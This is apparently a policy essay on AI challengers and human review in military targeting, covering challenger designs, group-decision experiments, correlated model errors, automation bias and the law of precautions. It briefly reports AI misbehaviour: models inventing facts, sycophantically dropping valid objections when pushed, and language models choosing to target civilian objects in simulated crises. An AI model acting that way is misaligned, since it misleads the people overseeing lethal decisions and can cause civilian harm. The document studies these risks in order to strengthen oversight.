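The simplest machine challenger checks for stale or conflicting data and doesn't try to identify the vehicle. When staff propose the launcher beside the warehouse as a target, the software reads the target file and lists the date and origin of each item. It flags evidence past its expiry date and separate reports that trace back to one source. It then compares the newest image of the site with the one in the file, and searches maps, business registers and lists of aid organisations for the address. The result might be "Image is 14 months old; a crane-hire firm registered here in March." A person decides whether that matters, and the software repeats the check until the weapon is released.

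Much of this needs only ordinary database software. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that its MetaConstellation platform, which combines data from many sensors, can already notify users when the data meet a rule they have set. A blank search result is weak evidence in a town where few firms register, so the software should report "nothing found" and never "clear". Searching the live internet for an address could tip off the enemy, so the force would need stored copies of the public records.

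A blind second model does try to identify the vehicle, but without seeing the first system's answer. It could work like this:

1. Software removes the first system's label, box and confidence score, along with any report that somebody wrote after seeing them.
2. It mixes the image with others from the same area, including some that nobody has proposed, so that the second model can't assume every picture contains a target.
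3. The second model gives a probability for each possible answer: launcher, crane lorry, some other vehicle, or impossible to tell.
4. The software stores those probabilities and only then compares them with the first system's.
5. If the two differ by more than a set margin, a person sees both answers beside the image.

The third design is a language model instructed to argue against the proposal to the human approver. It receives the evidence file and the proposal, then argues for a rival hypothesis as the red team schools taught. It ends with one observation that would distinguish a crane from a launcher. Language models sometimes invent facts, so another program checks that every item in the argument exists in the file. The approver reads a few lines, then answers the objection, asks for the observation, or overrides the objection and records why.

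An approver has to treat these outputs differently. A model instructed to object will object to every target, including the sound ones, so its objection alone is no evidence that the target is wrong. The approver has to weigh the argument itself, which takes time. Disagreement from the blind model is a warning even without an argument. Wood and colleagues point out more generally that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Invented facts are a serious danger with a language model and hardly a problem with a date check, but a date check can't detect a decoy.

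All three designs leave the decision with a person. This matches RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023), which predicts that large general-purpose models will fill gaps in human thinking about civilian harm but recommends using them to supplement analysts, not replace them.

### Experiments with language models as challengers

The experiment closest to the targeting problem is already rather old. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, recruited 350 people online and put them in 120 small groups. Each group read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. An AI model, separate from the devil's advocate, gave its prediction first. The researchers had deliberately trained that model on skewed data so that it did badly on Black defendants with few earlier crimes. In the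 main task, it was right on 37.5 percent of those cases and 62.5 percent of the others.

Some groups then discussed the case alone, while others had a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. The advocate argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and it either spoke only at the start or kept replying. Only the version that argued against the AI's prediction and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or very roughly six or seven percentage points. The evidence is thin (p = 0.047), and because Chiang and colleagues compared four versions with the control group, one result at that level could easily be luck.

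The gain came mainly on familiar kinds of cases. When the AI's prediction was wrong, no version of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed it, and this less encouraging result matters more for targeting. Chiang and colleagues suggest this may be because the advocate had the AI's recommendation but no information about how the researchers had trained the AI. A military version could receive a note on the first system's known weaknesses. If that system has trouble with vehicles under snow, the advocate should raise this whenever an image shows snow.

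The most accurate groups in the experiment also rated their own performance lowest and valued the information from their teammates less. If strike cells reacted the same way, a commander who asked the staff whether the challenger was useful might remove one that worked.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with GPT-5. The study gave 138 groups of three strangers a hiring problem in which each person held different facts about three candidates, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate. The group could find the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) agreed on the right answer. With an AI that wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) did, and the result was the same with an AI that wrote to each member privately. The model had no access to the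 candidates' ratings or the right answer.

That is an impressive gain, but the AI did three things: it summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to agree too fast. Córdova and colleagues did not test these separately, so the devil's advocacy may have contributed most of the improvement or none of it. A group also scored only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping people agree, but strike cells that hit the wrong target have usually agreed already.

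The prompting and summarising could still be useful in a strike cell. Software that detected when a team had gone silent and prompted its members to report what they could see would address the kind of communication failure seen in Kabul. It would have to work quickly, though, since these groups talked for at least five minutes and a strike cell may not have that long.

Differences in rank complicate the use of an AI challenger. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", who did tasks such as choosing whom to promote. In one version, an AI raised a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. People found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send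 doubts privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study examined how people experienced the discussion, so it can't show whether either version led to better choices.

One reason to keep the machine's objections separate from those of human analysts is that an approver needs to know whether "this may be a crane" comes from a program or from a sergeant who has watched the vehicle for an hour. Presenting the sergeant's doubt as the program's output would hide the better evidence and, judging by Lee and colleagues' results, might not even reassure the sergeant.

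Models can criticise other models with no people involved. In *DEBATE* (2024), one language model had to attack other models' arguments while they scored the quality of computer-written text. The method clearly beat earlier ones on two standard tests of such scoring. This supports the idea that a critic can correct a model's habits, but the task differs greatly from targeting. Nobody had hidden or disguised the text being scored, as an enemy may do with a target.

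None of these studies used drone video, trained military staff or a deadline measured in seconds. They justify building and testing a machine challenger, but they are far too little evidence for relying on one.

### Why a second opinion must be independent

Suppose two checkers look at the same wrong proposals, and each misses a share m of them. If their misses had nothing to do with each other, both would miss m². In practice their misses usually correlate to some degree, r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is then

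m² + r·m(1−m)

The second term is the overlap. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's score has a mean of m and a variance of m(1−m). Multiplying that variance by r gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds m². The table shows the result when each checker misses one error in five.

| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
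|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A buyer should ask about the figure in the last column. A supplier could truthfully advertise a challenger that catches 80 percent of errors in tests, but at r = 0.5 it would catch only 40 percent of the errors that the first checker let through. The earlier comparison of expected losses used the same 40 percent for h, the challenger's chance of catching a mistake, so a machine would need quite good test results to reach that value.

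Independence can even be worth more than accuracy. Suppose the first checker misses 20 percent and the force can choose its partner. One candidate misses only 10 percent, but its misses correlate with the first checker's at 0.5. The other misses 30 percent, with no correlation. The first pair lets 8 percent of errors through and the second pair 6 percent, so the worse model makes the better partner. (With unequal miss rates, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + r·√[m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂)].)

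Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Errors overlapped similarly when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs.

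The 60 percent figure cannot be used as r in the formula. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while r describes how much more often they are wrong together than chance would predict. Their tasks also involved text, not aerial images. But the study does show that models sold under different brand names can still make the same mistakes.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer in over 99 percent of the cases where both erred, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Shared training data could explain some of this overlap. A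 force that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

Using a weak model as the challenger has its own drawback. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker overrated models worse than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It underrated better models because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A weak challenger could likewise object to sound targets simply because the first system is better at recognising launchers.

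In targeting, two AI systems can share errors for reasons beyond the models themselves. If both learned from the same labelled pictures, and those contained no crane lorries of the local type, both may mistake the crane for a launcher. If one contractor supplies both, its engineers may have built the same assumptions into each. And if both receive the same blurred image, taken from an angle that hides the hook, training them differently won't make the hook visible. The best remedy is probably to give the challenger other evidence, such as a radar image or a picture from earlier in the day. A search of business records also helps, because flaws in the image can't affect it.

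A force could measure r before buying anything by running both systems on past proposals that later proved wrong and counting the misses. If each system missed 200 out of 1,000 and both missed the same 100, r would be (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.38. With only 20 known mistakes, the estimate would be too rough to use, so forces need to keep records of wrong targets, even embarrassing ones.

### Sycophancy

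Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. Models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. Albergotti lists sycophancy among AI's notorious failings but gives no example from targeting. In that setting, a model might read in the file that a general nominated the target and that the first system is 93 percent confident, then offer a weak objection or drop a good one as soon as the approver pushes back.

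Hiding those facts from the model also supports the blind design, because it removes much of the model's bias towards agreeing. Testers could measure the remaining bias by giving the model the same file twice, once with the label "launcher" and once with "crane lorry", and comparing its probabilities. A large difference means the model is following the label. Instructing the model to argue the opposite case prevents simple agreement but not a weak argument. The force should at least store the first written objection and show it to the approver unchanged, whatever the model writes later in the conversation. The general's opinion can't affect a date check that finds an image is 14 months old.

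Sycophancy is a good reason not to let a commander keep prompting the challenger until it agrees, but a much weaker reason to reject AI challengers in general.

### Alert fatigue and unflagged targets

Alert fatigue sets in when so many alarms are false that people stop reading them. Suppose a system proposes 5,000 candidates a day, of which 5 percent are wrong, and the challenger catches 40 percent of the wrong ones but also flags 5 percent of the valid ones. (All of these figures except the 5,000 are invented.) Staff would get about 338 alerts a day, or 14 an hour, and 100 of them would be correct. That seems manageable for a cell of ten. If only 1 percent of candidates are wrong, staff would get about 268 alerts a day, of which only 20, or about one in 13, would be correct, and an officer would need discipline to keep reading each one carefully.

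Some people in the experiments quickly lost patience. In the study by Chiang and colleagues, the advocate sometimes repeated itself, and one group decided to ignore it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) quotes a junior member of a group who thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy. Another junior member was glad not to be the only one who disagreed. The paper proposes, but does not test, the hypothesis that a moderate amount of challenge helps a group and too much overloads it.

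Designers can reduce interruptions. In the hiring experiment, GPT-5 rated how helpful each possible message would be from 0 to 100, and the system sent only those that scored above 70. It also held a message back if somebody had posted since it was drafted. A challenger in a strike cell could interrupt only for evidence that might change the decision, such as a new person in view, and leave the rest in the file. The force could then count how often each kind of alert proves right and switch off the useless ones. Making the checkers independent adds false alarms, however, because two unrelated checkers that each flag 5 percent of valid targets will together flag almost 10 percent.

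The proposals that the challenger does not flag are the harder problem. War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander ever sees. Here, staff might study the 338 alerts and approve the other 4,662 candidates with little review. About 150 of those, or 3.2 percent, would still be wrong. That is lower than the 5 percent error rate before the challenger's review, but still far too high to treat an unflagged target as safe.

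Still, the challenger could be worth having even if staff become somewhat less careful. Suppose they would catch half of the 250 wrong candidates without it. If they act on all 100 of its correct alerts, they need to catch only 25 of the remaining 150 to do equally well. The share they catch themselves could therefore fall from one in two to one in six before more errors got through than without the challenger. If they ignore most of the alerts, most of that margin disappears.

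A force can check whether the two AI systems share a blind spot by sending a random sample of unflagged proposals to a human challenger every day and seeing whether the human keeps finding mistakes that both systems missed. The force would also need to store each system's inputs and outputs from before and after the comparison. Investigators of the Kabul strike could ask people what they had assumed, but if an AI challenger fails to flag a wrong target, those records may be the only way to learn why.

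## The case that human review at this speed is not control

Some critics of AI-assisted targeting expect that a challenger, whether a person or a program, would look at every proposed target and never change a decision. They argue that when proposals arrive faster than anyone can examine them, approval becomes a formality and a challenger only adds a second one. They would slow the process down or keep AI out of parts of it.

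Witnesses warned members of the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch.

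The Pentagon's usual answer is that people make every lethal decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring, Lyngaas reports. He and the critics could both be right. If an officer would have approved whatever appeared on the screen, a human made the decision but did not affect which targets the force struck.

### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

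The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a "human rubber stamp" as someone who plans or launches an attack based solely on an AI system's output, instead of considering all the information reasonably available.

By this definition, the length of a review matters less than whether the reviewer checks anything beyond the software's output. An officer who sees a tank in clear video may need only five seconds, while another could spend 20 minutes rereading the software's own summary and still have checked nothing. But a reviewer with very little time can rarely look at anything except the output, so fast reviews tend to be rubber-stamping.

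Dorsey and Bo (2025) make this case on legal grounds in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue that the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting, the systems' errors and their users' biases are more dangerous together than separately. In their view, regulators have largely overlooked these systems because a human formally decides. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) argues that relying too much on computed estimates could displace the judgement this rule requires and make civilian harm seem normal. A challenger who asks only whether the target is the right one would not address that problem.

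Israel's Lavender system is the usual example of rubber-stamp review. According to +972 Magazine, it rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 as possible militants, and a human operator checked only that anyone above the threshold was male. Israel has argued that its forces verify such targets as they would without AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites later reporting in the *Washington Post* and concludes that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. It argues that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human decision was where to set the threshold, and a challenger working beside the final approver would have been involved too late to question it.

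Critics also fear that a challenger could make matters worse by making a fast process look careful. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes a related trend, in which people use the law of war to justify destruction and present AI support as a new form of protection. A lower error rate alone would not answer the critics, because the number of wrong strikes could still rise. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes and 5 percent hit the wrong target. A challenger cuts the error rate to 4 percent, and leaders feel reassured enough to double the number of strikes. Wrong strikes then rise from 50 to 80. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that a challenger would have this effect, because none of this kind is in regular use.

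### The duty to take feasible precautions

The main legal rule, in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the rule is probably also customary law, according to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025).

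Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, allowing for both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilians a precaution would save against its military disadvantages, such as slower operations, extra staff, more danger to the attacker's own troops and a lower chance of hitting the target. If the benefits outweigh the disadvantages, the force has to take the precaution. One of his examples is review time. When reviewers spend longer on each target, the same staff get through fewer targets, and a force may count that as a disadvantage.

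Limiting the duty to check targets to what is feasible causes trouble when the attacker chose the pace. Suppose a cell has enough staff to spend three minutes on each proposal, but a proper check of a warehouse and the supposed launcher beside it would take 20. The force's lawyer could say that 20 minutes were not feasible with so many other proposals waiting. A critic would reply that the force created the queue by deciding how many proposals the software should generate, how many reviewers to employ and how many targets to strike that day. If that queue excused the force from a check, the force could reduce its duty to each civilian by buying faster software.

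Wolf argues that the duty to take precautions covers every stage of AI-assisted targeting, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians. His stages run from deciding which people or objects are lawful targets, through choosing a method and the features for recognising them, to classifying and locating each one. In his example, a force carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target, but then orders its pilots to fly so high that they can't distinguish it from similar-looking civilian factories. This helps the critic, because the same reasoning requires officers who adopt a very fast method to consider precautions when they adopt it, not only when a proposal reaches the screen.

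But the force can also use his test to defend fast review, because speed can have military value. If striking many targets on the first day stops the enemy from launching missiles, slower review could lead to deaths too. Much therefore depends on what counts as harm from waiting. A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so the force would have to show that a general loss of tempo matters. When missiles are already in the air, the enemy has set the pace, and the need for speed is much harder to dispute.

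Existing law does not settle how much speed is too much. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI. Corn, the former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told him the question was "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors".

Wolf also thinks legal writers have concentrated too much on the person at the screen. With a system that rates people from 1 to 100, commanders could raise the threshold for flagging someone. The system would then flag fewer civilians by mistake but miss more fighters, without adding review time. This form of human control works even at high speed, but it applies to thousands of people at once and can't correct an error about one of them.

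### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

The case against fast review depends on the assumption that reviewers mostly go along with the software. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 in a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a nine-country survey in 2022.

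Participants learned to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten timed rounds of either 10 or 7 seconds, in which the researchers partly or completely hid some of the features. Participants gave an answer and then received advice from a supposed team member, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice.

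The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public did, but the rates depend heavily on which rounds are included.

| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of: | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views on AI) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
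| Rounds in which the advice was wrong and the first answer was right (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The first row understates deference, because half of those rounds had correct advice. The last row is closest to the main worry in a strike cell, that a reviewer who has correctly identified the crane will then accept the label "launcher". Kahn and colleagues do not report that figure, so it is an estimate. It assumes that people were right as often in these rounds as in practice, when cadets scored 77 percent and the public 52 percent. If the public scored 65 percent in the main rounds, for example, their figure would fall to about 28 percent.

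A score of 52 percent on a two-answer question is also hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Some of the public's deference may therefore have been sensible.

The cadets kept a correct answer roughly nine times in ten, which is clear evidence that they did not accept whatever the machine proposed. One failure in ten would still be serious if the reviewer were the last safeguard.

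A real strike cell could easily do worse. All participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas Maven's users see a yellow box around the object from the start. The advice was also wrong half the time, which gave people good reason to look for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. So a highly accurate targeting system may get less scrutiny than the unreliable advice in the experiment did.

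The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The ICRC considers automation bias especially pronounced under stress, and the experiment could reproduce only a little of that stress. Kahn and colleagues also measured only one kind of error, following bad advice. They could not measure the opposite error, in which people overlook something, such as a hospital sign in the corner of the image, because the software did not flag it.

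The earlier experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. It is now mainly of historical interest because its data come from 2022. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In the full sample, people changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

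### What reduces deference, and what it costs

The remedy that adds the least work is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. At ten seconds each, as in the easier version of the aircraft task, 5,000 candidates would take one person about 14 hours, or a team of ten less than an hour and a half. A real judgement would often take longer than a glance at a wing, but an analyst could make it while others worked out which aircraft was in range. The West Point study does not show how much this helps, because all its participants answered before seeing the machine's judgement, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

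Training takes weeks or months beforehand but adds no time to a strike. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain why the cadets did better, though they say they can't prove it. Their statistics give some reason to doubt it. Cadets knew much more about AI than the public did, but after controlling for cadet status, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The academy may admit people who already tend to check things, or the cadets may have taken a task about enemy aircraft more seriously. A course on AI might therefore not make an army's reviewers less likely to follow wrong advice.

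A third option is to show reviewers how often the system has been wrong. The experiment tested only a weak version of this, by giving participants a sentence about how much testing the adviser had gone through. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the sentence was reassuring and 4.6 percent when it was not. The sentence had little effect on members of the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

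Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, since cadets gave more weight to an adviser with better credentials. But the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the reassuring sentence probably made cadets more willing to accept bad advice as well as good. A reviewer would benefit more from a record of similar cases, such as "wrong on 4 of the last 20 lorries in this district". A reviewer could read that in a few seconds, but compiling it is much harder because somebody has to find out afterwards what each lorry was.

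Longer explanations of the machine's reasoning carry risks. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. The ICRC recommends that developers let users challenge an output and see how current the data are, without giving them more information than they can use.

The slowest remedy is to check the system's output against another source, such as a second sensor or a phone call to someone who knows the street. This could take minutes or hours, but it most directly meets the ICRC's standard because it gives the reviewer information that did not come from the software. A force that leaves no time for it would have to rely on quicker measures, which improve how reviewers examine the system's output but can't give them new information.

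### Too much distrust, and the record of slower targeting

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds, and members of the public did so in 45.1 percent. They conclude that this "algorithm aversion" is far more common than automation bias.

Those figures are almost certainly too high. Cadets received AI advice in 516 easier rounds, so the advice was correct in about 258. The paper counts 229 of those as rejections. But cadets usually answered correctly before seeing the advice, so in most of the 229 they must have already agreed with it and had nothing to change. On the same assumptions as before, cadets who had first answered wrongly received correct advice in about 59 rounds and changed their answer in about half.

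By this rough estimate, cadets ignored good advice about half the time when they needed it, but followed bad advice only about a tenth of the time when they needed none. Kahn and colleagues note that they can't separate distrust of the machine from the cadets' confidence in their first answers. Writing down an answer first is the easiest remedy, but it may make people more stubborn. It could also make a machine that challenges their decisions less effective. For example, an approver who has already decided that a vehicle is a launcher may dismiss a correct warning that it is a crane.

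The standard example of too little trust in a machine is the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The Navy's investigation supports a slightly narrower claim, that the system's data showed the plane climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In both accounts, the system's information was better than that of the crew who overruled it.

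Supporters of AI can add that people made serious mistakes long before software proposed targets. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. The Kabul strike followed eight hours of surveillance. Extra time lets people check a decision, but they may use it to collect evidence for a mistaken conclusion.

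Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reports from Gaza that suggest AI support can increase unlawful harm in some circumstances, and warns that a faster targeting cycle encourages reliance on unverified output. Hehir (2026) argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that errors become harder for people to catch as connected systems speed up. Hehir is campaigning for tighter rules, but the mechanism is plausible.

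Neither side can show whether strikes hit the wrong target more often with AI or without it. To find out, researchers would need the error rate per strike for both, with similar targets and similar time available. Hehir reports that when people asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part in the strikes. If that is true, neither the department nor its critics can show whether AI made its targeting more or less careful.

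### Slowing down, or leaving AI out

In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) makes the most sweeping proposal, opposing any reliance on AI to identify, select or engage targets. She regards AI's risks and inefficacies as permanent. That is a strong claim about software, and Maven's detections have already improved. A complete ban would also remove tools that search for civilians.

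The ICRC accepts that AI support can help forces reduce civilian harm if it is designed and used carefully. But it wants forces to ask first whether a task needs AI, and to use a system only for tasks and settings in which it has been rigorously tested. It would rule out some uses entirely, including any role in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It also opposes feeding AI-generated target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

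The ICRC thinks developers should retest a system whenever a change alters its function or effects. An experiment in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows why. Three language models, all since overtaken by newer ones, chose military actions in 90 simulated crises. Each model sometimes targeted civilian objects, but LLaMA-3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini-2.5 0.90 times. No human reviewed the models' choices, so these are not error rates for a strike cell. Still, replacing one model with another could change a system's behaviour a great deal, which is a concern given the Pentagon's 30-day goal for adopting new models.

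In the United States, any binding limit would probably have to come from Congress. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) describes steps by senators to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, and argues that important gaps remain. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers could usefully ask how long reviewers spend on each proposal and how often they reject one.

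A general speed limit would be hard to justify for a force under attack. It is much easier to justify for fixed targets that pose no immediate threat, where a reviewer could use the time to consult another source. A force could set a minimum review time for those targets, which would also limit how many it could approve. At 20 minutes each, ten reviewers working around the clock could review 720 a day. But reviewers could meet the minimum by leaving a file open on the screen, so the rule should also require them to name one piece of evidence that did not come from the system.

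Forces could find the right pace by experiment. In training, they could mix proposals known to be wrong into a reviewer's queue, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. They would then increase the number of proposals per hour and count how many planted errors reviewers caught. If reviewers caught nine in ten at 20 proposals an hour but only three in ten at 60, the force would have a good reason to stay near 20 or add reviewers. Running the same test with and without a challenger would also show whether the challenger changes decisions. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, such as a crane lorry that looks like a launcher from above.

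## Does assigned disagreement improve decisions?

Each of the four views on strike-time challenge makes an assumption about whether people decide better when someone is assigned to disagree with them. Researchers have tested this for decades, mostly on students and managers, but have defined "better" differently. Some studies measured whether groups considered more information, others whether people became less confident, and only a few whether they reached the right answer more often.

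Assigned disagreement can make a group less confident without improving its decisions. Suppose a strike cell proposes 100 targets, of which 5 are wrong, and is equally sure of them all. A challenger who makes the cell less sure of every target may stop valid strikes as well as wrong ones. The cell's decisions improve only if it comes to doubt the 5 wrong targets more than the other 95.

### Devil's advocates in business cases

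The older experiments gave groups a company's problem and asked for a plan. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. In devil's advocacy, someone attacked the proposed plan, while in dialectical inquiry two sides argued for opposing plans. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan reported in 1986 that both kinds of argument led to better plans than consensus did. To find out why, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with that of its average member. Only the groups that argued produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member.

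Later comparisons disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two business-simulation experiments with final-year students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left participants better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus. But in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups an open-ended planning task and found that groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, though they took longer.

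Charles Schwenk reviewed the research on devil's advocacy in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

This is encouraging, but a company's plan has no correct answer to check it against, so somebody has to rate its quality. A high rating would not show that a targeting decision was correct, because a strike cell could write an excellent argument for treating a crane lorry as a rocket launcher. Devil's advocacy also gives a discussion more structure, and Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) that the gain may come from the structure rather than the disagreement. If so, a checklist might help as much as an opponent.

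### Groups with a right answer to find

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' own experiment is more useful for targeting because the task had a right answer. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. One candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only part of this information, selected so that the best candidate looked the worst. The group therefore had to pool what its members knew, as in the hiring experiment with GPT-5.

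The students first chose a candidate privately, and the researchers then put together groups that agreed or disagreed.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that disagreed mentioned 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 54 percent in groups that agreed. They also talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the disagreeing groups' better decisions mainly to this fuller discussion.

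Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.044), and about three quarters of those groups still chose badly. Stasser and Titus, who devised this kind of task in 1985, had earlier found the opposite. In their test, 12 percent of groups with conflicting preferences succeeded, compared with 24 percent of groups that agreed. A dissenter who is right appears to help far more than one who only disagrees, so a force should probably choose challengers for their skill at recognising vehicles before their skill at arguing.

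The table also gives a rough estimate of h, the chance that a challenger catches an error. Groups with a mistaken dissenter made about 20 percent fewer wrong decisions than groups that agreed, and groups with a correct dissenter made about 59 percent fewer. The earlier comparison of expected losses used an assumed value of 40 percent. If its other values stay the same and few targets escape, a challenger who catches 20 percent of errors is justified only when a wrong strike is at least about 6.6 times as bad as a missed valid target. For a challenger who catches 59 percent, the threshold falls to about 2.2 times.

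But the experiment gives no usable estimate of f, the chance that a challenger wrongly stops a valid target. In every group in the table, most members started out wrong, so a dissenter had almost no opportunity to talk a group out of a right answer. By contrast, most proposals in a strike cell are probably right.

The pilot task also resembles only some targeting mistakes. It models the communication failures in the Kabul strike well but fits poorly when everyone in a cell misreads the same video, because then nobody has the missing fact.

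### Real and assigned dissenters

The students in the pilot experiment believed what they argued, but a devil's advocate may not. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes how the psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this matters. Each participant favoured low compensation in a case and read arguments that supposedly came from other group members, though the researchers had written them all in advance. In some groups, one "member" argued for high compensation. The researchers presented the same arguments either as that person's true opinion or as devil's advocacy they had requested.

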